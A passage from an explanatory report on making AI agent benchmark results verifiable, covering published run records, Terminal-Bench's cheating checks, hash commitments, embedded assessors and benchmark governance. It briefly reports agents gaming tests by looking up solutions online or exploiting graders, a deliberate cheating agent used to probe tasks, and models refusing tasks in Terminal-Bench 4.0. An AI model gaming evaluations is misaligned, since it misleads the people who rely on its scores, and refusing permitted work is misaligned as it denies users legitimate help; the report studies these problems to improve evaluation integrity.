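*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide published in November 2026 by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argues that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to examine or build on. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the guide recommends protecting the test items where necessary but publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design. This is close to the previous section's division between general rules and task-specific answers.

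The guide's main example shows why the scoring method should be open. An agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement that reveals defects in graphene. In the guide's test, a script that skipped the fitting and just read off the height of each peak got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only this ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide's grader also checks the fitted values. An outsider could spot such a loophole in published grading code without seeing the test spectra.

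The example also shows why it is useful to count failures by type. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 attempts. It left no results file in 11 and got the fit wrong in two. These problems need different fixes, but a failure of either type lowers the score by the same amount.

Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish information about the benchmark as well as the runs, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, which test requirements are missing from the instructions, what the operator did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the operator would also publish a score for those alone.

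OpenAI and Anthropic already attach footnotes about memorisation to some of their coding scores. Buyers can't tell from a footnote how many points to subtract, but a second score would give them a rough idea. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, where it would make the most difference because outsiders currently can't check those scores at all.

Governments are also working on common practice. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in 2026 under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has refocused on the science behind AI evaluations.

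### A complete record for one result

Suppose a company tests Model M on RepairBench, an invented benchmark with 100 Python bugs, and reports a score of 73%. The record below combines the proposals above:

| Part | Published record |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | RepairBench 2.1.0, all 100 tasks |
| Model | Model M, version of 12 October 2026, through its developer's own interface |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, at most 32,000 tokens per reply |
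| Harness | OpenLoop 1.4.2, with its full prompts, a command line and a file editor |
| Limits | 60 minutes per attempt, 8 GB of memory, no internet access |
| Environment | The digest of each task's container image |
| Run dates | 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Scoring rule | Every test must pass; the grader also checks work left when time runs out; crashes count as failures; the score averages five attempts per task |
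| Outcomes | 500 attempts: 365 passes, 95 wrong repairs, 25 failures at the time limit, 5 refusals, 10 container crashes |
| Graded fraction | 490 of 500 (98%), all except the crashes |
| Score | 365/500 = 73.0%, with a 95% interval from 65.6% to 80.4% |
| Cost | 600 million input tokens at $1 per million and 10 million output tokens at $8 per million, or $680 |
| Earlier trials | Three configurations; the score comes from a new run of the best one |
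| Task review | Two engineers read every task and removed six; on the 60 tasks newer than the model's training data, the score is 71.0% |
| Re-grading | 72.4% under version 2.0.0; repaired tests turned four failures into passes and one pass into a failure |
| Rollouts | All 500, with an author for each action; the company removed access keys and nothing else |

Much of the record follows a template that Moghadasi and Ghaderi published with their audit. The template omits the number of configurations the company tried first, which readers need to judge how much of a score could be luck. They also need the number of attempts per task, because about half of the variance in Wiedmann and colleagues' agent experiments came from repeating the same configuration.

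### Which disputes would the record settle?

Suppose another team recomputes the score and gets 74.5%. Readers can use the record to explain the difference without rerunning anything. Since 365/490 is 74.5%, the team must have left out the ten crashes.

Even if all ten attempts that crashed for lack of memory had passed, the score would be only 75.0%, so the crashes can't explain the whole gap to a rival's 85%. More memory might also let the agent use other methods, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, but measuring that effect would require a re-run.

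Next, a university repeats the test with a three-hour time limit and gets 81%. Only 25 attempts failed at the 60-minute limit, so the extra time can directly explain at most 5 of the 8 points. The university should look for another difference in the set-up, though the remaining 3 points could also be due to chance.

If a user complains that one of the tests rejects a correct repair, anyone can run a fairer test on the stored files. The operator can then correct the scores of every agent with stored attempts, for far less than the $680 it would cost to rerun this agent.

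The record would not settle other disputes. The agent scored 71% on the 60 newer tasks and 76% on the 40 older ones. This gap might be a sign of memorisation, but the older tasks may just be easier, and 5 points is well within the noise for so few tasks. A suspicious reader might also think that the company tried thirty configurations and reported three, and nothing in the record could prove otherwise.

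Even so, records like this would have helped explain the conflicting AutomationBench scores of September 2026. Marie could only list possible causes, but with these records readers could have compared Anthropic's and Meta's set-ups line by line.

### Private data and secret prompts

An agent's rollout can contain anything the agent read, including customers' names and company documents. Masters and colleagues therefore let a team publish the full rollout, publish it with parts removed, restrict access to it, or publish only a summary or description. The card has to state what is missing and why. Withholding material protects private data but can make re-grading impossible, for example if the team removes a customer record that the grader needs.

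Companies may also regard their harness's prompts as trade secrets. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the prompt in place of the text. A reader can use the hash to confirm that two runs used the same prompt, but cannot tell whether the prompt contained hints about the benchmark. This gap is serious because, in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, the information given to the agent had a larger effect than the time budget or the size of the model.

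### Storage and effort

Run records take little space, so storage is a weak reason not to publish them. In the archives that Masters and colleagues released, an average run took about 91 kilobytes for τ-bench and 4 megabytes for MAESTRO, which has unusually large records. At those sizes, five attempts at each of 500 tasks would take between about 0.2 and 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Wiedmann and colleagues released more than 18,000 rollouts with their benchmark. Saving a whole container after every attempt would take far more space, but a grader often needs only the files that the agent changed.

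The effort depends on whether people or software fill in the record. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that they must complete by hand. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agent tools to save a record at the end of every run. Their audit found omissions but no false statements, so they expect automatic records to help more than stricter peer review.

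Shared services can reduce the work further. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) tested six open models on a Google engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's servers, which ran the containers and stored the rollouts. Such a test would usually need a workstation and a laptop that stays awake for a day.

People still have to check the rollouts for private data and answer the bug reports that follow. Automatic checks of the record also have limits. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program rejects a record with a missing field but accepts one with a temperature of 999.

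A leaderboard could still start without anyone's agreement by accepting a record with each entry and listing any missing fields beside the score. Companies would then have a reason to fill them in, because gaps look bad next to a competitor's complete record.

### Rollouts as training data

The strongest objection to publishing rollouts is that successful ones contain the answers. If the company released all 365 successful attempts on RepairBench, it would probably reveal working repairs for most of the tasks, even if the tests and reference solutions stayed secret. Later models could then be trained on those repairs. HAL's encryption offers only partial protection, because the decryption script is public.

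If the tasks are hidden, the sensible compromise is to publish the record in two stages. The operator can publish the settings, limits, scoring rule, outcome counts and cost with the score, since these reveal almost nothing about particular tasks, and release the rollouts when it retires the tasks. Until then, outsiders can recompute the score from the counts but can't re-grade the attempts.

Some researchers want to train models on published rollouts, which does much less harm once the tasks are retired. They need accurate labels, though, and HAL's airline records still mix the grader's actions with the agent's.

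### A complete record of a wrong result

Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that a paper could get full marks in their audit and still describe a bad experiment. RepairBench, for example, could have a perfect record even if its tests rejected good repairs. Similarly, disclosing a benchmark's version number does not remove contamination. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, lists faults that audits have repeatedly found in widely used agent benchmarks, including fragile or incomplete graders, harnesses that agents can exploit, contamination and missing statistical tests.

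Disclosure makes it more likely that somebody will find a fault. If HAL had kept its rollouts private, Liu could not have traced the 13-point gap to the grader.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard when a team can choose what to disclose. Masters and colleagues concede that a rollout card can't prevent researchers from picking the metric that makes their results look best, or from publishing the card for their best run and deleting the others.

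## How can a result be verified?

A company can delete its worst runs before publishing its records, so readers have good reason to want a check that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. Several kinds of check are in use or on trial, but all of them require trust in somebody, whether the team that submits the result, an outside tester or a chip manufacturer.

### Inspecting what submitters hand in

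Terminal-Bench tightened the rules of its 2.0 leaderboard after users discovered that some submissions contained task answers and that some agents had found solutions on the internet. Under the new policy, submitters must provide a rollout for every passing attempt, and an AI agent judges each rollout.

If a model exploited a loophole, usually by looking up a solution, the maintainers score that attempt zero and keep the rest of the submission. If the submitters altered the benchmark to help their agent, for example by changing the time limits, or gave it information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again.

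Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the maintainers promised to publish the judge so that teams could test their rollouts before uploading them. Suppose an agent passes 356 of 445 attempts (80.0%) but looks up the answer in 18 of those passes. Scoring those 18 as zero lowers the result to 76.0%. If the judge also wrongly flags seven honest passes, the result falls to 74.4%, and the submitter will appeal. If it instead misses seven of the lookups, the score is 1.6 points too high and the submitter has no reason to complain. Appeals only correct the errors that hurt the submitter, so the maintainers also rely on other users to report cheating later.

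Relying on a submitter's rollouts also means trusting the submitter. A rollout can show that an agent downloaded a solution, but a dishonest team could edit the file or run a stronger model than the one it named. The policy doesn't require rollouts for failed attempts, so outsiders can't check whether those attempts crashed or the agent did the task badly. The files also don't prove that the team submitted its first five attempts at each task rather than its best five.

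### Letting someone else run the agent

An outside tester can rule out most of these tricks by running the agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, the researchers behind HAL, made a case for this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with very simple methods. One method, which they called "warming", asked a model for a program, ran the example tests, and tried again up to five times with a little more randomness each time.

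Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. The papers that introduced the agents hadn't reported cost prominently or compared the agents with such simple methods. As a result, many researchers had credited the agents' accuracy to elaborate planning and debugging, when trying again might have worked as well. Kapoor and colleagues also found errors that had inflated scores in evaluations on HumanEval and WebArena.

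The team built HAL to fix this by running everyone's agents in the same way. As *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* explains, a developer only has to wrap the agent in one Python function that accepts a task and returns a response. HAL's evaluation framework then starts the containers or virtual machines, runs hundreds of tasks at once, logs every call to the model, applies the benchmark's grader and updates the leaderboard. Connecting a new benchmark used to take up to a week of someone's work, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more, but the framework cut both to hours.

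The 21,730 rollouts in the first round cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. A company selling the models would have little reason to advertise some of the results. For example, setting a model to reason for longer gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Readers of HAL have to trust HAL instead of the developers' harnesses, limits and choice of runs, and Liu later found errors in HAL's scores and costs. Foundations and Princeton University provide most of HAL's funding, though OpenAI and Google gave it free credits to test their models.

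An independent tester can also underrate a model by running it in a poor harness. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) includes CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in research papers. According to its website, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the harness that HAL had been using. The automatic grader gave it 77.8%, and the HAL team raised this to 95.5% after fixing grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

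HAL has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The models at the top of its tables all date from 2025. Independent testing is a continuing expense, and buyers can't get HAL results for the current models.

### Running the test on a host's servers

A hosting company can let anyone start a test, but run the containers and write the records on its own computers. This makes it harder for a submitter to tamper with the records.

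Rogge's November 2026 test of six open models on Hugging Face's servers showed that this is practical for long agent tasks. The benchmark was Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, whose tasks are private. Rogge used harnesses built for other purposes and published the code that connected the parts.

One company wrote the tasks, others built the models, and a third party ran the test. This separation removes some of the conflicts of interest that make readers suspicious of closed benchmarks. Open models also help because a host can run them on its own machines, which keeps hidden tasks from the models' developers.

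The host can see the tasks and could change the records, so readers have to trust it with both. It may also have an incentive to please customers. Prime Intellect, for example, sells hosted training and offers hosted evaluations on hundreds of environments contributed by users. A host that trains a customer's model and then tests it is in much the same position as Scale AI with its SEAL leaderboards.

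Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) describes a more open system, in which anyone can submit a model's score and a "verified" badge marks results that can be reproduced. The badge is useful evidence that nobody invented the score. But HAL also marked its τ-bench rows as verified while half of one harness's conversations went ungraded, so readers need to know what a badge covers.

### Assessors inside the company

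No outside test can establish how many versions of an agent a company tried before it published a score, or whether the tasks were in the agent's training data. Someone who could read the company's internal records might find out. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let in outside assessors, but the announced work concerns safety and alignment, not leaderboard scores.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Assessors can see this evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.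 Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrated how much those redactions can remove. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, but they couldn't check the reasoning themselves.

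OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. The fullest accounts of the terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes further conditions.

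| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, some internal evaluations and many past rollouts, for six weeks | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, in a four-month pilot |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
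| Other limits | None announced on the conclusions | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| May the assessor explain how redactions affected its report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule about employees could matter a lot if assessors ever checked benchmark scores. Suppose an engineer confirmed the reader's suspicion in the RepairBench example, telling an assessor that the company had tried thirty configurations and reported three. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the assessor found the runs in the records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

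OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the four assessors good choices, but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

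Some of the safeguards are stronger than those on most benchmarks. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and has to approve its staff. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But an assessment that depends on secret records is very hard for anyone else to repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

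### Publishing a fingerprint in advance

Cryptography can replace some of this trust with a calculation that anyone can repeat. The simplest tool is a hash commitment, which lets the operator of a hidden test prove later that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. It works like this:

1. Before testing any agent, the operator puts the tasks, tests, grading code and averaging rule into one file and adds a long random number.
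2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. This string is the file's fingerprint, like the digest of a container image.
3. It publishes the fingerprint, with the date, somewhere it can't later edit.
4. It tests the agents and publishes their scores, but keeps the file secret.
5. When it retires the tasks, it publishes the whole file, including the random number.
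6. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint of that file and compare it with the one from step 3.

If the two SHA-256 fingerprints match, the operator has revealed the file it started with, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Nobody can recover the tasks from the fingerprint either.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the answer. Suppose an operator published the fingerprint of only the answer to the date-library task, 28 February 2025. An outsider could compute the fingerprint of every day in 2025 and find the match within 365 tries. If the file also contains a random number of 256 binary digits, the outsider would have to guess that number too, which is infeasible.

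A commitment would prevent several of the abuses that a closed benchmark allows. The operator couldn't quietly drop ten tasks that a favoured customer's model had failed. It couldn't decide whether to exclude crashed runs after seeing which agent the exclusion would help. It could still repair a broken test that it found after publishing the fingerprint, but it would have to publish the score under both versions.

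The method also suits a benchmark that releases its tasks in batches. For 300 hidden tasks, the operator can publish 300 fingerprints, each made with its own random number, in a text file of about 19 kilobytes. Outsiders can check each batch when the operator retires it, while the other tasks stay secret.

Operators could still cheat by publishing fingerprints for ten versions of a test and revealing only the version with the most flattering results. Readers can guard against this if each fingerprint includes the benchmark's name and version, because they can then count the versions that the operator never revealed. A fingerprint also doesn't show how the test was run, which is a harder problem. The operator may have tested the agents on a different file, or given one company an early copy of the right one.

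### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Trusted hardware could link the fingerprint to the run. A secure enclave, the protected part of a computer that Google used in its double-blind pilot, can sign a statement of which software it loaded. If the statement listed the fingerprints of the model, harness, tasks and grader next to the score, readers could compare them with the fingerprints published in advance. Readers would have to trust the chip maker and whoever checks the signature, but they wouldn't have to take the operator's word for which files it used.

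*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmark organisation MLCommons among Google's partners in that pilot. The pilot didn't test agents on long tasks. For an agent benchmark, the signed statement would also have to cover the containers, and if the agent could use the internet, part of its environment would be outside the enclave.

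A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. After the test, it provides a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint produced the replies to the test prompts. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for single replies from language models, but making the proof takes far more computation than producing the reply. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving the $680 RepairBench run would cost $680,000. A complete proof of an agent test would also have to cover more than the model, including every command in the container and any compilers and databases that the agent started. The public leaderboards of SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench do not use such proofs.

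A proof of the grading alone looks more realistic. The operator would publish the fingerprint of its hidden tests and later prove that 365 of the 500 stored repairs passed them. This would take much less computation because the model doesn't run again. Readers would know that the operator had counted honestly, even though they couldn't see the tests, but they would still have to trust that the named agent wrote the repairs.

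Neither these techniques nor a complete record can show whether a benchmark is good, so people still need to read the tasks and the rollouts. On HAL's airline tasks, a perfect proof would have confirmed that the software ran exactly as written, including the step that left conversations ungraded.

### Who can afford a repeat?

The price of re-running a benchmark varies widely. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which has agents use real websites. The team never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the run to cost about $20,000, half of what it spent on all 21,730 rollouts.

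Repeating an evaluation once often isn't enough to verify its result. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one harness scored 42.3% for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40.0% for $1,577. If checking this 2.3-point lead took nine runs of each system, as Bjarnason and colleagues estimate for a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, it would cost about $15,700. Some of HAL's cost figures are double what they should be, but even half that total would be a lot for a university group to spend on one comparison.

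A company that tests its own model pays only for the computing, while outsiders pay the list price. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 for Opus 4.1 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most expensive models are therefore likely to get the fewest independent checks, even though buyers risk the most money on them.

Checking a random sample is much cheaper and will catch a large fraud. Suppose the company behind RepairBench's 73% had invented perfect results on 20 of the 100 tasks, none of which its agent can solve. An outsider who re-runs ten tasks chosen at random will include at least one of the 20 with this probability:

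1 − C(80, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 90%

Rerunning 10 tasks five times each takes 50 rollouts and costs about $68 instead of $680. If the company claimed five passes on a task and the rerun produced five failures, the difference would be hard to explain as bad luck. A small fraud is much harder to catch this way. If the company had invented the results on only two tasks, the sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

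Repeating a result also requires the same model to be available. HAL's team found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. A routing service such as OpenRouter may also send requests for one model to copies with different levels of compression, which can behave differently. Several of HAL's harnesses also broke when OpenAI stopped accepting a particular setting for o3 and o4-mini.

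Suppose a model scores 73% on a 500-task benchmark in March, and a model with the same name scores 69% in June. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the drop could just about be chance. If each score is instead the average of four runs, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and a 4-point drop is a clear sign that something changed, which might be the model, the provider's servers or the harness. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from the HAL team's later work on reliability, recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to detect a silent decline.

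Anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights and use a hash to confirm that it's the version originally tested. For a closed model, a dated version name helps only while the company keeps that version available. After the company withdraws it, outsiders can't re-run the test and can only check the stored rollouts.

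## Who should set a benchmark's tasks and rules?

Re-running a benchmark, even perfectly, can only confirm that its operator followed its own rules. Someone must first choose those rules, including the mix of tasks, and that choice can determine which agent wins even if the benchmark contains no errors. Suppose agent A solves 80% of coding tasks and 40% of office tasks, while agent B solves 65% and 70%. On a benchmark with 60 coding tasks and 40 office tasks, B leads by 67% to 64%. With 80 coding tasks and 20 office tasks, A leads by 72% to 66%.

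### Six decisions

Community governance means people outside the organisation that started a benchmark help run it, under rules that anyone can read. They might help decide which tasks to admit, when to change the grader, how to settle disputes, when to retire tasks, who runs the tests or who pays for them.

A public benchmark gets worse over time unless it is also governed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on how groups look after shared resources, counts a benchmark as governed if it has clear rules for contributions, accountable maintainers and a way to retire contaminated tasks. τ²-bench, for example, was open enough for Liu to find its faults, but by November 2026 no maintainer had answered Liu's reports.

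Different kinds of organizations run benchmarks. For example, the company Scale AI runs SEAL, an academic group runs HAL, and an open community runs Terminal-Bench. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models.

| Decision | Company (SEAL) | Academic group (HAL) | Consortium (MLPerf) | Open community (Terminal-Bench) |
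|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit tasks | Scale AI | The team picks existing benchmarks | Working groups, usually with outside advisers | Anyone proposes, maintainers approve |
| Change the grader | Scale AI | The team, or the original benchmark's maintainers | Working groups, before a deadline | Anyone proposes, reviewers check |
| Settle disputes | Scale AI | The team | The companies that submitted results | Maintainers |
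| Retire tasks | Scale AI | The team | Working groups | Maintainers |
| Run the tests | Scale AI | The team | Each company, with checks by its rivals | Maintainers, or submitters whose records they check |
| Pay | Scale AI | Mainly foundations and Princeton | Members and submitters | Sponsors, including ranked developers |

A company can act quickly and pay for the work, as Scale AI did when it revised SWE-Bench Pro. HAL's team has no model of its own to sell, but it has paused adding new models. A government body can be independent and have a steady budget, as with NIST and its face recognition tests.

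### Competitors as referees

MLPerf has a detailed procedure for letting competitors judge each other's results, though it doesn't test agents. Under its rules as of 2024, a review committee includes the chairs of the relevant working groups, two MLCommons officials and a representative of every organisation that submitted a result. If the committee can't reach what the rules call "grudging consensus", the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation. Other committee members can vote only to break a tie, which is settled by a random number generator if no neutral official is able and willing to vote.

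Companies may vote on objections to their own results. The rules describe this as a "balance of interests" in which each company has a reason to favour itself, but its rivals on the committee have a reason to stop it. After the submission deadline, the companies spend a week looking for faults in each other's results, a week deciding on objections and a week making corrections. MLCommons publishes the results in the fourth week.

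A similar committee could help with agent benchmarks, because AI developers have the expertise and the motive to find faults in a competitor's run. Engineers from Meta and Anthropic could probably have worked out together why their AutomationBench scores differed.

However, rivals can also agree on rules that suit all of them. MLPerf keeps its deliberations confidential, and companies can withdraw results in the third week, after they have seen everyone else's. A company could therefore enter five systems and withdraw the three that compare badly, leaving readers with only the better results, as with Arena's private variants.

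Outsiders also have little influence. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow only members and test partners to submit results for review, and anyone else who publishes an MLPerf score must label it unverified. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, voting members elect the board, and organisations on a US export-control list can join but can't take part in the non-public reviews. The main counterweight is an advisory board for each new subject area, which can reject a proposed benchmark, though some working groups may skip it. Working groups are also supposed to try hard to get opinions from people who don't submit results.

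This process is slow. Planning starts 28 weeks before the submission deadline, and each group can add at most two benchmarks per round. By contrast, Terminal-Bench released version 3.0 in July 2026 and version 4.0 in August. Hardware buyers may not mind waiting seven months, but a new agent benchmark could be nearly solved by then.

### How Terminal-Bench admits and retires tasks

For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench invited anyone to help write 100 tasks, of which the best models should solve at most 30%. A contributor first reads a public list of criteria and posts an idea for the maintainers to approve. The maintainers would probably reject the date-library bug from the first section because leading models could solve it too easily. If they approve an idea, the contributor builds the task and submits it to a public repository, where reviewers ask for changes.

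Justin Bauer, a research scientist at Snorkel AI who reviews tasks for the benchmark, describes the main checks in a post on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

- An automated reviewer applies 35 criteria, including whether someone could derive the tests from the instructions.
- The reference solution must score 1, and an agent that does nothing must score 0.
- Leading agents attempt the task, and people read the records to see whether failures were the agent's fault.
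- Another agent tries to cheat.

The second check would have caught the fault in τ-bench that gave an idle agent a score of 38%. But Bauer later studied the hardest tasks in the finished set and found that a few were unsolvable, although all of them had passed every check. In some, the instructions didn't match the grader, and in others the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed.

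More than 100 people, including eight senior reviewers, wrote or reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0. The release had 74 tasks and a best score of 34.4%, missing its targets for both.

Anyone can report a fault in Terminal-Bench after a release. For version 4.0, the maintainers decided which reports described real faults, then made and reviewed the repairs. Outsiders can follow these steps in a public list of planned work, and there are similar lists for coming versions. Contributors can also attend a weekly meeting.

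The maintainers follow a precise rule for retiring easy tasks, removing one when all the latest models from every family solve it five times out of five. Other removals require more judgement. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks because models refused to do them. Suppose two agents had each solved 33 of the original 74 tasks, but one had refused both of these and the other had solved both. If these had been the only two removals, the first agent would score 33/72 (45.8%) and the second 31/72 (43.1%). The maintainers would have broken a tie by deciding that refusals didn't belong in the test. That may well be the right decision, but readers should be able to see who made it and why.

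Anyone can contribute to Terminal-Bench and see most of the reasoning behind its decisions, but a small group of maintainers has the final say on proposals and on cheating.

### PeerBench's secret tests

Terminal-Bench's contributors can read every task, but community governance can also work with secret tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken*, a paper from October 2025, proposes a platform called PeerBench on which outsiders write and review hidden tests. It works in six steps:

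1. A contributor writes a set of test questions and a scoring program. The platform records a fingerprint of both, so the contributor can't change them later.
2. Every registered model takes the test once. The contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores.
3. The platform assigns at least three reviewers at random. They see small random samples of the test, check them against the fingerprint, re-run the scoring and rate the test's quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2.
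4. The platform turns the ratings and the contributor's reputation into a weight for the test.
5. The test joins a pool of live tests. The platform retires a test whose weight is zero or, if there is none, the oldest one, and publishes its questions, answers, scores and reviews.
6. The platform updates everyone's reputation and the public rankings.

The weight in step 4 comes from this formula:

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

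Here q is the average rating, weighted by reviewers' reputations, and ρ is the contributor's reputation. Suppose three reviewers with reputations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 rate a test 2, 1 and −1. The average is (1.6 + 0.8 − 0.4)/2.0 = 1.0. If the contributor's reputation is 150, the weight is 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15.

A model's overall score is the weighted average of its test scores. If it gets 80% on this test, which has a weight of 1.15, and 40% on another with a weight of 0.60, its score is (1.15 × 80 + 0.60 × 40)/1.75, or about 66%, compared with a plain average of 60%. Anyone can repeat this calculation from the published weights and scores, but they can't check the questions until the test is retired.

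The formula is provisional, and it wrongly gives weight to some tests with negative ratings. A contributor with a reputation of 200 or more gets 0.6 added to the weight of every test, so a test with an average rating of −0.5 would still have a weight of 0.25. The same test from someone with no reputation would have zero weight. Giving zero weight to any test with a negative rating would fix this.

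### Fake and colluding reviewers

PeerBench participants have to prove who they are, for example with a university email address. In the full design, they would also put down a deposit and lose it for misconduct. These measures make fake accounts harder to use, but real reviewers could still collude.

Suppose a fifth of a large pool of reviewers collude, and all reviewers have equal reputations. If each test gets three reviewers at random, the chance that at least two of them are colluding is:

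3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

If two-fifths collude, the figure is 35%. The reputation system for reviewers could then make things worse, because it rewards those whose ratings match the consensus. On a test with a colluding majority, an honest reviewer looks unreliable. Reviewers can also see each other's ratings of the same test, so a lazy reviewer can protect their reputation by copying. Hiding the ratings until everyone has submitted would remove that temptation.

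Publishing tests after they are retired provides a second check, since anyone can then read them and report misconduct, but by then the tests have already affected the ranking. The PeerBench proposal also calls for an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, and for published statistics on each test's topics and difficulty. It suggests that NIST or MLCommons could host the service, which would bring back some features of a government body or consortium.

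PeerBench has a public prototype, which shows that its parts can work together in a website. *Benchmarking is Broken* reports no experiment on whether PeerBench's rankings are accurate or whether its reviewers can resist collusion. The paper's principles call for running models in a sealed environment, but the prototype sends questions to the developers' servers, where they can leak. A new model's first score is therefore preliminary until the tests that predate it are retired.

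An alternative is to test all registered models at the same time on fresh questions and then discard the questions. This is fairer, but developers would have to wait for the next session and contributors would have to keep writing new tests. PeerBench plans to offer both methods. Its examples are mathematics, code generation and translation, so it would need rules on containers, harnesses and time limits before it could compare agents.

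### Funding by the companies being ranked

Terminal-Bench needs a lot of money because every major version requires new runs. On Snorkel AI's page for Terminal-Bench 4.0, costs are listed for 22 leaderboard entries and total about $80,000. Terminal-Bench acknowledges grants for its leaderboard experiments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute. The first four develop models on the leaderboard, and their models hold the top 12 places.

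This is weak evidence of favouritism, because companies with strong models are also the ones most likely to fund hard benchmarks. But the funders' involvement can go beyond money. To set the time and memory limits for version 4.0, the maintainers used a method that Anthropic had published, and the person who devised it ran the experiments. The new version also changed which agent was ahead:

| Model | Developer | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
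|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |

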